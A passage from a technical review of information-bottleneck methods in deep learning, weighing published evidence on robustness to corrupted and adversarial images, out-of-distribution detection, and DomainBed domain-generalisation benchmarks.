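### Accuracy on corrupted images

In *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, Fischer and Alemi (2020) tested the conditional entropy bottleneck on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, to the test photographs of ImageNet, a standard 1,000-class image set. Results are usually summarised as the *mean corruption error*, which divides a network's error on each kind of corruption by that of AlexNet, an early image network, and averages the ratios. For example, a network that misclassifies 40% of blurred pictures scores 50%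 on blur if AlexNet misclassifies 80% of them.

Fischer and Alemi trained 86 networks, six with the ordinary loss and 80 with CEB. The networks varied in depth and width, and some used AutoAugment, a set of automatic image alterations applied during training. For each design, they picked the compression strength with the best accuracy on clean test images. They report that the chosen networks made fewer errors than ordinary ones on ImageNet-C and on ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 natural photographs that tend to mislead classifiers. Larger networks and AutoAugment also helped. Choosing the compression strength without looking at the corrupted images makes the comparison more convincing, since someone deploying a network would not have those images.

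A smaller test on corrupted CIFAR-10 images compared two strengths of compression. The mean corruption error, relative to a different baseline network, was 61.2 at β = 0.007 and 52.0 at β = 0.5. (Both CEB papers report ρ, where β = 1/(1 + e^ρ).) The test did not include a network without a bottleneck, and both networks were trained with AutoAugment, which changes brightness and contrast, two of the corruptions tested.

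Fischer also found that stronger compression went with a smaller drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the same ten classes. Accuracy fell from 97.5% on the original test set to 93.6% with β = 0.5 (stronger compression), and from 97.1% to 91.9% with β = 0.007.

### Early results on adversarial inputs

Alemi and colleagues attacked their VIB networks for MNIST, averaging each network's predictions over 12 random draws of Z. They compared these networks with a deterministic network and one trained with *dropout*, which switches off random units during training. When the fast gradient sign attack could change each pixel by 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1, the deterministic network classified about 5% of digits correctly and the dropout network about 16%. The VIB networks did better than both, and their advantage grew with β.

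Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack uses an optimiser to search for the smallest input change that causes an error. It reduced both baselines to 0% accuracy, while the VIB networks kept significantly more accuracy over a broad range of β. But the VIB networks were surprisingly robust even when β was close to zero, where there is almost no compression. Alemi and colleagues attribute this to the form of the network, which behaves roughly like a quadratic classifier. This comparison, which is the kind needed to address Amjad and Geiger's criticism, suggests that part of the gain comes from something other than the compression term.

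For ImageNet, Alemi and colleagues trained a small VIB classifier on 1,536 features from a pretrained network. At β = 0.01, it kept about 31 nats of information per image and reached 80.12% accuracy, against 78.75% for a deterministic version and 80.4% for the original network. They then attacked 30 correctly classified images, trying to make each network label them "soccer ball". The attack always produced that label with the other two networks, but did so in only 17 of 30 cases with VIB.

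Every attacked image received a wrong label, including those in the other 13 attacks. The changes to the images were about 6.7 times as large for the VIB network as for the deterministic version. This may mean that the VIB network is harder to fool, but a poor search also produces large changes, because the size of a successful change is only an upper limit on the smallest one that would work.

The CEB papers used *projected gradient descent (PGD)*, which takes many small steps in the direction that raises the loss and returns to the permitted range after each one. Fischer compared 60 networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and found that CEB was more robust than VIB at every compression strength and more robust than the deterministic network at every strength except the weakest. Raising β from 0.5 to 0.73 added little robustness and greatly reduced accuracy.

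The most striking claims concerned CIFAR-10. Fischer and Alemi trained 25 large networks at different values of β, of which the eight with the strongest compression collapsed to guessing. The other 17 had about the same accuracy on clean images as an ordinary network:

| Network | Clean images | Attack limiting each pixel | Attack limiting total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.4% | 8% | 66% |
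| Adversarial training (Madry and colleagues) | 87.3% | about 46% | 45.7% |
| CEB, no adversarial training | 93.9–95.1% | many above 46% | over 80% for the best |

If these figures were right, a bottleneck would give more robustness than adversarial training without lowering clean accuracy as adversarial training does. However, the networks had no batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales activations, and CEB networks of the same design and size that did have it rarely exceeded 10% accuracy under the per-pixel attack. This should have caused some concern, because it is odd for protection that supposedly comes from compression to depend so much on an unrelated layer.

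Zaidi and colleagues listed adversarial robustness among the advantages of VIB in their 2020 survey. A re-evaluation the following year put this in doubt.

### When the attack fails instead of the defence

A gradient attack follows the slope of the loss. If the loss is flat near an image, or its slope is misleading, the attack can miss an error well within the allowed perturbation size, and the network then appears robust. Researchers call this *gradient obfuscation* or *gradient masking*.

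Suppose an input is a single number, currently 0, and the attacker may move it by up to 0.2. The network misclassifies every input below −0.1, but near 0 its loss rises slightly to the right. An attack that starts at 0 moves right and finds no error. An attack that starts at a random point in the permitted range lands in the error region a quarter of the time. One random start therefore misses the error with probability 75%, and ten starts all miss it with probability 6%. If every test input were like this, the network would appear to have 75% accuracy under an attack with one random start, although its true accuracy under attack would be zero.

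Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), including Alemi, the first author of the VIB paper, tested VIB and CEB for this problem in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*. On MNIST they reproduced the large gains under the fast gradient sign attack, but the results were suspect. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 can turn every image solid grey, so no classifier should exceed the 10% accuracy expected from guessing, yet the VIB networks did. With enough random starts, PGD reduced their accuracy to zero at a limit of 0.2 per pixel, and at a limit of 0.1 it made VIB less robust than the deterministic baseline.

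On CIFAR-10, even some ordinary networks scored higher than Madry's adversarially trained network under a single run of PGD. Korshunova and colleagues then combined several stronger attacks, using different loss functions, many restarts and up to 200 steps. Each pixel could change by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. The accuracy of ordinary networks fell to 0%. The CEB results varied widely between random seeds, and the best network, with β = 0.12, kept 15.8% accuracy. Plots of its loss around test images showed large flat areas, unlike plots for adversarially trained networks.

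Very little of the earlier gain survived the stronger attacks. It disappeared on MNIST, and the best remaining advantage on CIFAR-10 was 15.8 percentage points. Even that may overstate the network's robustness, because a better attack might find more errors. Korshunova and colleagues call their results inconclusive on whether bottlenecks make a network more robust than an undefended one. They used a smaller network than Fischer and Alemi, so they did not retest the exact models behind the original claims, but they showed that the original kind of attack is an unreliable test of this kind of model.

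Fischer checked for gradient masking by creating attacked images on one network and testing them on another. His CEB network resisted these images even better than direct attacks, and he concluded that it did not mask gradients. The check was reasonable but too weak to support this conclusion, because one of the two source networks was itself a CEB model, whose gradients may have been just as misleading, and because attacks often lose strength when they move between networks.

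#### Two small problems

Korshunova and colleagues also tested VIB on a problem similar to the two-bit pictures of shape and background. The sign of one feature, which ranges from −10 to 10, determines the label. A second feature ranges from −1 to 1, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. The exact bottleneck objective favours keeping only the sign of the first feature. The trained VIB classifier used both features, so moving the second by 1 caused errors. The researchers suggest several possible causes, including the approximate objective and the optimiser.

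Their other example, from Tsipras and colleagues, has one feature that matches the label 95% of the time and 100 weak features, each equal to 0.3 times the label (±1) plus noise of variance 1. An attacker who can move each weak feature by 0.6 can reverse its relation to the label. Korshunova and colleagues expected compression to favour the single strong feature, and VIB was more robust, but only when it sampled Z at test time.

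The exact objective would instead select the weak features, which the attacker can reverse. The sign of their sum matches the label 99.9% of the time, so an encoder that stores only this sign carries 0.683 nats about the label, compared with 0.495 for the strong feature. Both encodings carry 0.693 nats about the input. Any robustness that VIB showed on this problem must therefore come from the noise or from imperfect optimisation.

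### The HSIC bottleneck

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, replaced mutual information with HSIC, the kernel measure of dependence. Their method, HBaR, adds two penalties to the ordinary loss at every layer j:

minimise cross-entropy + λₓ Σⱼ HSIC(X,Zⱼ) − λ_y Σⱼ HSIC(Zⱼ,Y)

A low HSIC(X,Z) provably limits the variance of the network's output. This is only partly reassuring, because an accurate classifier needs some variance. For two equally common classes labelled 0 and 1, a perfect classifier's output has a variance of 0.25, while an output with no variance is the same for every input.

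A second theorem bounds the average change in output caused by a small input perturbation. It assumes normally distributed inputs, and the bound grows with the number of input dimensions. As stated, it covers one fixed perturbation added to every input, whereas a real attacker chooses a different one for each. The theorem helps explain why the penalty might work, but it does not guarantee that a trained image classifier is robust.

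Wang and colleagues tested HBaR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They report that it consistently improved robustness when added to adversarial training, including TRADES and MART, two refinements of the standard method. It also outperformed ordinary training and VIB when no adversarial examples were used in training. The evaluation is considerably stronger than those in the original VIB and CEB papers because it included AutoAttack, a combination of attacks designed partly to cope with gradient masking, which Korshunova and colleagues also used.

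*IB-RAR* (2023) takes a similar approach using mutual information. It applies the penalty only to layers that were robust in its own tests, and it also reports gains with and without adversarial training. In both cases the evidence comes from the method's developers. The results with adversarial training seem more useful, because they measure what a bottleneck adds to a defence that already works. A bottleneck used alone has to provide all the robustness, and its objective does not specify which perturbations an attacker may use.

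### The compression term as a warning signal

The *rate* is VIB's compression penalty for a single input, KL(p(z|x)‖r). It measures how far the encoder's output for that input lies from the reference distribution, so a high rate can be a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

In the earlier example, the encoder had mean x/2 and standard deviation 1, and training inputs lay between −1 and 1. Those inputs have rates of at most 0.125 nats, whereas an input of 100 has a rate of 1,250 nats. A threshold of 0.125 nats accepts every training input and flags everything outside the range. The encoder is unconstrained outside the training support, which undermines the stability bounds but makes detection possible here. The same lack of constraint also allows an encoder to map an unfamiliar input to a familiar representation, in which case the rate stays low.

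Fischer tested the idea with networks trained on Fashion-MNIST. The unfamiliar inputs were random noise, MNIST digits, clothing pictures turned upside down and images altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack. The deterministic network has no rate, so he used the entropy of its predicted label probabilities instead. The scores below are *AUROC*, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher warning score than a random familiar one, so 50% is guessing:

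| Unfamiliar inputs | Deterministic (entropy) | VIB, β = 0.02 | VIB, β = 0.5 | CEB, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 93.5% | 100% | 57.1% | 100% |
| MNIST digits | 88.4% | 100% | 66.7% | 94.4% |
| Upside-down clothing | 88.6% | 100% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 90.7% | 100% | 98.7% | 99.7% |

The weakly compressed VIB network was the best detector, so keeping more than the minimum information did no harm here. The strongly compressed network was close to guessing on two of the four tests. Fischer attributes this to a loss of information about the label, which the network's lower accuracy also suggested.

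Some of the published figures are inconsistent. For upside-down clothing, the table reports an AUROC of 90.7% for CEB, but also a false positive rate of 0% at a true positive rate of 95%, which would require an AUROC of at least 95%. The large differences between networks probably still hold, but the exact values are doubtful.

The last row shows that a network can detect attacked images and still misclassify them. The VIB network with β = 0.02 separated attacked images from normal ones perfectly, yet the attack changed its answer 55.2% of the time. The attack succeeded only 35.8% of the time against the other VIB network, which was slightly worse at detection. An attacker who knew about the detector would try to keep the rate low, which this attack did not do.

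#### Features designed for detection

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extend a method they first published in 2025. They apply the bottleneck to an already trained network and make the relevant variable U, which is 1 for unfamiliar inputs and 0 for familiar ones. The method turns the network's existing feature Z into a new feature S. With β on compression as before and κ as the weight on the whole bottleneck term, it solves

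minimise −[KL(p₁‖p₀) + KL(p₀‖p₁)] + κ[−I(S;U) + βI(Z;S)]

where p₁ and p₀ are the distributions of S for unfamiliar and familiar inputs. The first bracket rewards separation between them. Used alone, it has no best solution in a simple Gaussian example, because multiplying the feature by a larger number before adding noise always separates the two groups a little more. The cost of I(Z;S) makes the best multiplier finite.

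The solution depends on what unfamiliar data look like, which nobody knows in advance. Mondal and colleagues solved the problem numerically for three assumed distributions. Strong compression flattened the response to large feature values, much like the existing method ReAct, which clips them. For unfamiliar data with heavier tails than a Gaussian, the best response also set small values to zero, as other detectors already did.

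In practice, the method uses a function made of three straight segments, which can imitate all these shapes. The function has seven parameters, chosen to maximise detection performance on a validation set of familiar and unfamiliar images. The information terms therefore motivate the family of functions but are not used directly in the final fit. The detector passes the altered features through the original classifier and calculates an *energy score* from the classifier's outputs.

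The tests covered more than 20 detectors. The following AUROC figures, in per cent, are for ImageNet. "New classes" averages five datasets whose images belong to none of the training classes. "Shifted images" averages eight sets, including corrupted, attacked and computer-generated pictures:

| Detector | New classes | Shifted images | ImageNet-C alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, features unchanged | 84.03 | 69.04 | 82.54 |
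| Mondal and colleagues | 89.00 | 71.23 | 84.70 |
| ASH | 88.71 | 70.44 | 83.91 |
| Temperature scaling | 83.39 | 71.73 | 86.29 |

For new classes, altering the features clearly improved on the unchanged energy score but only slightly on ASH, which removes small activations. The method ranked second or third on three smaller benchmarks. For shifted images the gain was smaller, and temperature scaling, which only divides the classifier's outputs by a constant, performed best. The tuning used unfamiliar images from OpenImage-O, one of the five sources of new classes in the test, so the method could perform worse on a completely unexpected source.

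In these benchmarks, MNIST now serves as unfamiliar data for networks trained on colour photographs, and ImageNet-C as a set of shifted images to detect. Originally, networks had to label the images in both sets correctly. The early VIB and CEB scores are mainly of historical interest because they come from older networks, and the adversarial scores also come from attacks that are too weak.

Making a classifier more robust to corrupted images can make the corruption harder to detect. Suppose an encoder gives each blurred image the same representation as its sharp original. The classifier then labels both identically, but a detector that uses only the representation does no better than chance, with an AUROC of 50%. A poor detection score on blurred images may therefore mean that the detector is weak or that the encoder ignores blur, and the classifier's accuracy on those images is needed to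 tell which.

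## Results on domain-generalisation benchmarks

A *domain-generalisation* benchmark trains a model on several environments and tests it on an unseen one. IRM and its bottleneck variants were designed for this setting, but researchers used to run the test in such different ways that their scores were hard to compare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced DomainBed to test every method with the same procedure.

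DomainBed has seven image datasets. Coloured MNIST and rotated MNIST are synthetic, and each environment in rotated MNIST turns the digits by a different angle. VLCS combines photographs from four older collections, and Terra Incognita uses photographs from four wildlife cameras. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet each show the same kinds of object in different styles.

### One run, step by step

PACS has four environments: art, cartoons, photographs and sketches. A run that holds out the sketches goes like this:

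1. Split each environment's images into 80% and 20%.
2. Draw 20 random hyperparameter settings, including the learning rate and any penalty weights that the method uses.
3. For each setting, train a ResNet-50 network on the larger splits of art, cartoons and photographs. The network starts from weights learned on ImageNet.
4. Choose one of the 20 settings with a selection rule.
5. Measure accuracy on the larger split of the sketches.

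The procedure then holds out each of the other environments in turn. ERM scored 84.7% on art, 80.8% on cartoons, 97.2% on photographs and 79.3% on sketches, averaging 85.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the study three times with new random choices, so their error bars include variation from the random hyperparameter search.

They compared three selection rules for the fourth step:

- *Training-domain validation* uses accuracy on the smaller splits of art, cartoons and photographs. It assumes that the test data resemble the training data.
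- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* trains three extra models for each setting. Each leaves out one training environment and is scored on it. The setting with the best average is then used to train on all three.
- *Test-domain validation* uses accuracy on the smaller split of the sketches. Someone deploying a model would not have these labels, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this rule an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark.

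"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compared 14 algorithms by training 58,000 networks. Under every model-selection rule tested, no algorithm's average accuracy was more than one percentage point above that of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and no improvement was statistically significant at the 5% level. Some previously reported gains over ERM disappeared when the methods were tested under the same procedure. RSC, for example, had a published score of 87.8% on PACS, above ERM's 85.5%, but in later DomainBed results from Dong and colleagues it scored 86.2% and ERM 86.7%.

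This is partly because ERM had previously been run with weaker networks and less tuning. Many of the specialised methods also become nearly identical to ERM when their penalty weight is close to zero, so a tie with ERM can mean that the hyperparameter search chose a weight too small to have much effect.

### Scores for the bottleneck methods

The 14 algorithms did not include a bottleneck method. Ahuja and colleagues later added code for IB-ERM and IB-IRM to DomainBed, and other researchers used the benchmark for related methods. The scores below come from four sets of experiments:

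- The *training-domain* rows are DomainBed's own results, with ResNet-50 for the photographs and drawings and three repetitions. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reprints them for six datasets and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) for DomainNet.
- The *one camera* rows come from Ahuja and colleagues, who used ResNet-50, training-domain validation and three runs, and held out only one of the four cameras.
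- The *leave-one-out* rows come from Li and colleagues, whose method is the Invariant Information Bottleneck (IIB). They report using the smaller ResNet-18 for VLCS and PACS and ResNet-50 for larger datasets. Their main text does not give the number of runs.
- The *test-domain* rows come from Dong and colleagues, who averaged three runs. Their main text does not name the network. Their method is IDM, the distribution matching described earlier, which has no penalty on I(X;Z).

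All figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Selection | Method | Coloured MNIST | Rotated MNIST | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | ERM | 51.5 | 98.0 | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 |
| Training-domain | IRM | 52.0 | 97.7 | 78.5 | 83.5 | 64.3 | 47.6 | 33.9 |
| One camera | ERM | – | – | – | – | – | 49.8 | – |
| One camera | IRM | – | – | – | – | – | 54.6 | – |
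| One camera | IB-ERM | – | – | – | – | – | 56.4 | – |
| One camera | IB-IRM | – | – | – | – | – | 54.1 | – |
| Leave-one-out | ERM | 36.7 | 97.7 | 77.2 | 83.0 | 65.7 | 41.4 | 40.6 |
| Leave-one-out | IRM | 40.3 | 97.0 | 76.3 | 81.5 | 64.3 | 41.2 | 33.5 |
| Leave-one-out | IIB | 39.9 | 97.2 | 77.2 | 83.9 | 68.6 | 45.8 | 41.5 |
| Test-domain | ERM | 57.8 | 97.8 | 77.6 | 86.7 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 41.3 |
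| Test-domain | IRM | 67.7 | 97.5 | 76.9 | 84.5 | 63.0 | 50.5 | 28.0 |
| Test-domain | IDM | 72.0 | 98.0 | 78.1 | 87.6 | 68.3 | 52.8 | 41.8 |

Only rows with the same selection label are comparable. IDM's 87.6% on PACS does not show that IDM is better than IIB, because ERM also scores 3.7 points higher in Dong and colleagues' rows than in Li and colleagues'.

The camera that Ahuja and colleagues held out is not representative of the other three. *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports IRM accuracies ranging from 39.6% to 56.2% across the four cameras. IRM's accuracy for the first camera is 54.6% with an error of 1.3. Ahuja and colleagues give the same figures, so they probably took their baselines from DomainBed's published results. Their other benchmark-like test, the original coloured MNIST, covers only the environment with reversed colours, so it does not belong in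 the table's first column.

IIB averages 64.9% over the seven datasets, compared with 63.2% for ERM and 64.0% for MLDG, the best of the 13 baselines. Its largest gain over ERM is 4.4 points on Terra Incognita, where the reported error is 1.4 points for each method. Four methods in the comparison scored higher than IIB on that dataset. ERM's score there also looks low, because an earlier version of the DomainBed paper (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reported 46.2% for ERM under the same selection rule, slightly above IIB's 45.8%.

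IDM's average accuracy across the seven datasets is 71.2%, 2.6 points higher than ERM's. Coloured MNIST accounts for about four-fifths of that gain, and the average gain on the other six datasets is only 0.6 points.

#### How much the baseline moves

Differences this small are hard to interpret because ERM's score depends on who runs it. *Domain Generalization via Rationale Invariance* (2023) quotes the usual 85.5% for ERM on PACS but obtained 83.1% in a new run, also with ResNet-50. That 2.4-point drop is larger than most of the gains in the table. Several later papers, including one from 2025, also give 85.5%, but most reprint the figure rather than rerun ERM, so they do not independently confirm it.

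The choice of network matters even more. With ResNet-18 and default hyperparameters, *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports 79.8% for ERM and 80.9% for IRM on PACS, whereas ERM scores higher than IRM in DomainBed's ResNet-50 results.

Li and colleagues' PACS result is hard to interpret because their baselines may have used a larger network than IIB did. Their ERM score of 83.0% is much closer to the 83.3% that the 2020 DomainBed paper reports for ResNet-50 under the same selection rule than to the 79.8% it reports for ResNet-18. If the baselines used ResNet-50 and IIB used ResNet-18, the table understates IIB's advantage.

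### Why coloured digits and photographs disagree

DomainBed's score for coloured MNIST averages three very different tests, each of which holds out one environment. Colour usually matches the label in two of the environments but not in the third. *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* reports that ERM's accuracy is 71.7% and 72.9% when the first two are held out, and 10.0% when the third is. In the first two tests, the training data include the third environment, so colour matches the label only about half the time overall and ERM learns to use the digit's shape. In the third test, colour matches the label 85% of the time in training but 10% of the time in testing, and ERM relies on colour.

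A classifier that used only the digit would be right 75% of the time in all three environments. Nearly all the room for improvement is therefore in the reversed environment, where a method that discards colour can gain about 65 points. Holding out the sketches in PACS offers no comparable gain. The sketches show the same classes of object as the other images, and there is no single feature that the classifier could drop to make the problem easy.

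Dong and colleagues describe this as a difference between concept shift, which coloured MNIST creates deliberately, and covariate shift, which dominates the other datasets. OoD-Bench, a 2022 study by Ye and colleagues, similarly distinguishes *correlation shift*, in which familiar features relate to the label in a new way, from *diversity shift*, in which features appear in the training data or the test data but not both. Both are measured from 0 to 1 on features that do not determine the label. When coloured MNIST holds out the reversed environment, colour has a correlation shift of 0.75, because its agreement with the label falls from 85% to 10%, and a diversity shift of zero, because both colours occur in every environment. A feature that marks a picture as a sketch has a diversity shift of 1 if the training data contain no sketches. Ye and colleagues found that algorithms that did well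 on datasets dominated by one kind of shift often did poorly on those dominated by the other.

Methods other than bottlenecks show the same pattern. *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* rebalances training batches to weaken spurious correlations. Adding this to IRM raised its accuracy on coloured MNIST from 52.0% to 59.2%. The effect on the photographic datasets was mixed, with accuracy falling from 78.5% to 76.5% on VLCS and from 47.6% to 46.5% on Terra Incognita. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) reports average accuracies between 75.8% and 77.0% for the eight methods it compares on VLCS.

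Data augmentation also narrows the gap on photographs. DomainBed randomly crops and flips them, alters their colours and turns 10% of them grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) describe augmentation as "feature removal", since it trains the network to ignore the features it alters. ERM on photographs therefore already discards some information that a person has chosen to remove. The MNIST datasets get no augmentation. Turning every digit grey would solve coloured MNIST, but only because the experimenter already knows that colour is the spurious feature.

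#### What the theorems cover

The theorem behind IB-ERM allows spurious features to take new values, so it covers some new backgrounds and colours. A change from photographs to sketches probably violates its support-overlap and linearity conditions, because the network has to recognise an animal from lines instead of fur and shading. IRM's guarantees concern correlations that vary between training environments, so coloured MNIST is a natural test for them. However, it has only two training environments, far fewer than the linear theorems require.

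The bound from excess information is more general, but we cannot tell from training on photographs, art and cartoons how much excess information the encoder would keep about sketches. The theorems therefore give little reason to expect a large gain on PACS or DomainNet, and the small gains there do not contradict them.

### Choosing β without target data

Researchers have to choose β with one of the same three selection rules. The effect of the rule is easiest to see in the 2020 DomainBed results, where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz applied all three rules to the same methods:

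| Selection rule | Coloured MNIST, ERM | Coloured MNIST, IRM | PACS, ERM | PACS, IRM | All seven, ERM | All seven, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 52.0% | 51.8% | 85.7% | 84.4% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 83.3% | 82.9% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Test-domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 87.1% | 84.6% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM's lead on coloured MNIST is 11.7 points with test-domain validation and disappears with training-domain validation. IRM can evidently find a better classifier, but training-domain validation does not select it. When the reversed environment is held out for testing, a classifier that follows colour is right about 85% of the time on the validation data, compared with 75% for one that follows the digit, so validation favours the colour classifier. Validating on one of the two training environments and training on the other doesn't help,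 because colour matches the label in at least 80% of cases in both.

IDM's 72.0% also depends on test-domain validation. In a separate experiment on the reversed environment, IDM reached 70.6%, almost as high as the 71.0% of a network trained on grey digits. For this experiment, Dong and colleagues compared models by the lower of their training and test performance and chose the model with the highest result, so the test environment again influenced the choice.

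Training-domain validation works better when the stable feature completely determines the label. On the covariate-shift version of coloured MNIST, IB-ERM scored 71.80% with training-domain validation and 71.65% with test-domain validation. A model that follows the digit loses no accuracy on the validation data here, so validation does not penalise the compressed model.

#### Searching for two penalties

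For Terra Incognita, Ahuja and colleagues drew each penalty weight log-uniformly between 0.1 and 100,000. If a weight works well only within one particular factor of ten, 20 draws will include a suitable value 97% of the time. IB-IRM needs suitable values for two weights at once, and under the same assumption for each weight, 20 draws will include a suitable pair only 43% of the time. This may partly explain why IB-IRM often does worse than the better of IRM and IB-ERM, although it contains both as special cases. Dong and colleagues similarly suggest that a limited search held IDM back on Terra Incognita, since it has more hyperparameters than most of its competitors.

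The search on coloured MNIST was coarser. Ahuja and colleagues describe a grid of 25 values uniformly spaced between 0.1 and 18,000 for methods with one penalty, and a five-by-five grid for IB-IRM. If the spacing was linear, they tried no weight between 0.1 and 4,500 for IB-IRM. That range includes 0.58, the weight they use to calculate how compression speeds up learning.

#### How sensitive the scores are

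Li and colleagues searched for β between 0.0001 and 0.001. On rotated MNIST, with the invariance weight fixed at 100, those two values gave the following accuracies:

| Classifier | β = 0.0001 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 95.1% | 61.1% |
| Nonlinear | 97.3% | 63.2% |

A tenfold increase in β lowered accuracy by about 34 points. Raising the invariance weight from 1 to 100 at the lower β changed accuracy by less than one point. These results come from a single dataset, which is fairly unsuitable for compression because ERM already scores 97.7% on it. Still, the loss from a poor β is many times larger than the average gain Li and colleagues report from a good one.

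Their ablation on the covariate-shift version of coloured MNIST is weak evidence that the compression term helps. Accuracy was 74.23% (±4.80 points) for the full method and 66.93% without compression. The baselines disagree sharply with earlier work, with ERM scoring 11.16% here and 60.27% in Ahuja and colleagues' version. The ablation scores and their errors are also identical to those for a different synthetic test based on CIFAR-10, so at least one set is probably a copying mistake.

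#### Does I(X;Z) predict accuracy?

Compression measured on the training data does not, in general, predict accuracy under distribution shift. On Coloured MNIST, the digit-only and colour-only encoders retain the same amount of information but differ greatly in test accuracy. Measuring compression is therefore not a general method for choosing β without target labels.

I(X;Z) could still correlate with accuracy among networks trained in similar ways on real photographs. The benchmark scores from Ahuja et al., Li et al. and Dong et al. cannot show whether it does, because none of the three papers reports measured values of I(X;Z) alongside them. A useful study would train the same noisy network at many values of β, estimate I(X;Z) for each version, and check whether its relation to accuracy holds across several held-out environments.

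### Field data

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) themselves questioned whether some of the datasets are realistic, since someone who wants to classify cartoons can collect and label a few. They suggested medical images from different hospitals and driving scenes from different cities as better tests.

WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a collection of datasets for testing models under distribution shift. In one, a classifier must find tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital, and in another it must identify animals at new camera locations. The tissue dataset uses three hospitals for training, a fourth for validation and a fifth for the final test, so researchers can choose β on an unfamiliar hospital without using the test data. This doesn't guarantee a good choice, because the fourth hospital may differ from the fifth, but it is more realistic than choosing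 β on the test hospital.

The main experiments on IB-IRM, IIB and IDM do not include WILDS. The closest dataset they include is Terra Incognita, where the results are too mixed to predict how a bottleneck would perform in a new hospital.

### Pretraining on the "unseen" environment

Pretraining can expose a network to the kind of data that a benchmark later holds out. In DomainBed, ResNet-50 starts from weights trained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs. When PACS holds out its photographs, the network trains on art, cartoons and sketches, but it has already learned from more than a million photographs. ERM's accuracy is 97.2% on held-out photographs and 79.3% on held-out sketches. Pretraining probably explains much of this difference, although photographs may also be easier to classify.

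*Domain Generalization via Rationale Invariance* attributes MIRO's poor result on PACS to the distance between the target images and the pretraining images. MIRO keeps a network's features close to their pretrained values, which helps only if those features suit the new environment.

Web-scale pretraining extends the problem to almost every style in these benchmarks, since hundreds of millions of web images include sketches, clip art and paintings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2025) filtered a web-scale dataset by style and trained CLIP models, which learn from images and their captions, on the filtered sets. They found that a significant part of the models' apparent ability to handle new styles came from examples of those styles in the training data.

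A comparison between ERM and a bottleneck method is fair if both start from the same weights, but pretraining changes what the comparison measures. If the pretrained network already represents sketches well, a bottleneck penalty has less to correct, and it may remove pretrained features that were not needed in the training environments. A high score on sketches could then reflect how much of the pretrained representation the method preserved. To test generalisation to a new style, researchers would need to remove that style from both the pretraining data and the training environments.

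## Bottlenecks in pretrained and language models

A network pretrained on hundreds of millions of images already represents animals, backgrounds and drawing styles, so a bottleneck added afterwards mostly selects among existing features. If the encoder stays frozen, the bottleneck cannot add features that the encoder lacks.

### Which representations are optimal under covariate shift

Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, ask which representations guarantee good predictions in a new domain. They set aside the problem of limited data. In their setting, someone trains a classifier on Z with unlimited data from one random source domain s, then uses it in a random target domain t. Several classifiers may be equally good on the source, so the definition assumes the choice that turns out worst on the target. A representation is *optimal* if it minimises

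E[max L_t(h) over all h that minimise L_s(h)]

where L_s and L_t are a classifier's losses in the two domains and the average is over pairs of domains. The theory makes two main assumptions:

- One predictor that sees the full input is optimal in every domain. For log loss this is ordinary covariate shift. If the loss counts only mistakes, it is enough that the most likely label for each input stays the same.
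- Every domain calls for the same set of predictions. In classification, each label must occur in each domain.

Ruan and colleagues prove that a representation Z of the input X is optimal if and only if Z has the same support in every domain and some classifier on Z predicts as well as the best classifier on X across all domains.

Suppose the domains are photographs and sketches of cows and camels. If Z records both the animal and the style, a classifier trained on photographs has no examples of the value "sketched cow", so it can label sketched cows "camel" and still be optimal on the source domain. If Z records only the animal, it has the same support in both domains and predicts the label well. A constant Z also has the same support in both domains but predicts poorly.

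The support condition is weaker than requiring Z to have the same *distribution* in every domain. For example, cows can make up 10% of the photographs and 50% of the sketches, as long as both animals appear in each domain. The theory does not cover Colored MNIST because reversing the colours changes the most likely label for each picture, which violates the first assumption.

A second result is that a representation chosen without any knowledge of the target domain may beat a constant one on some targets outside the source support, but for each of these there are many where it does worse. The theory therefore requires some exposure to the target domain, and this exposure makes pretrained networks hard to evaluate on benchmarks.

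#### Captions in place of labels

The theorem calls for labels from every domain, which nobody has in practice. Ruan and colleagues replace the label with a second view of the input, A, such as a caption. Captions work if they determine the best prediction and if the same range of captions occurs in every domain. The training objective is then

minimise −I(A;Z) + λB(Z,D)

where D is the domain and B is a bottleneck that pushes the supports together. A contrastive loss, which asks the network to pick the right caption out of several, gives a lower bound on I(A;Z). There are two versions of B:

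- The *contrastive adversarial domain (CAD)* bottleneck penalises I(Z;D). It compares each image's representation with others in the batch and raises the loss when the most similar ones come from the same domain. If class labels are available, it uses the separation penalty, I(Z;D|Y), instead.
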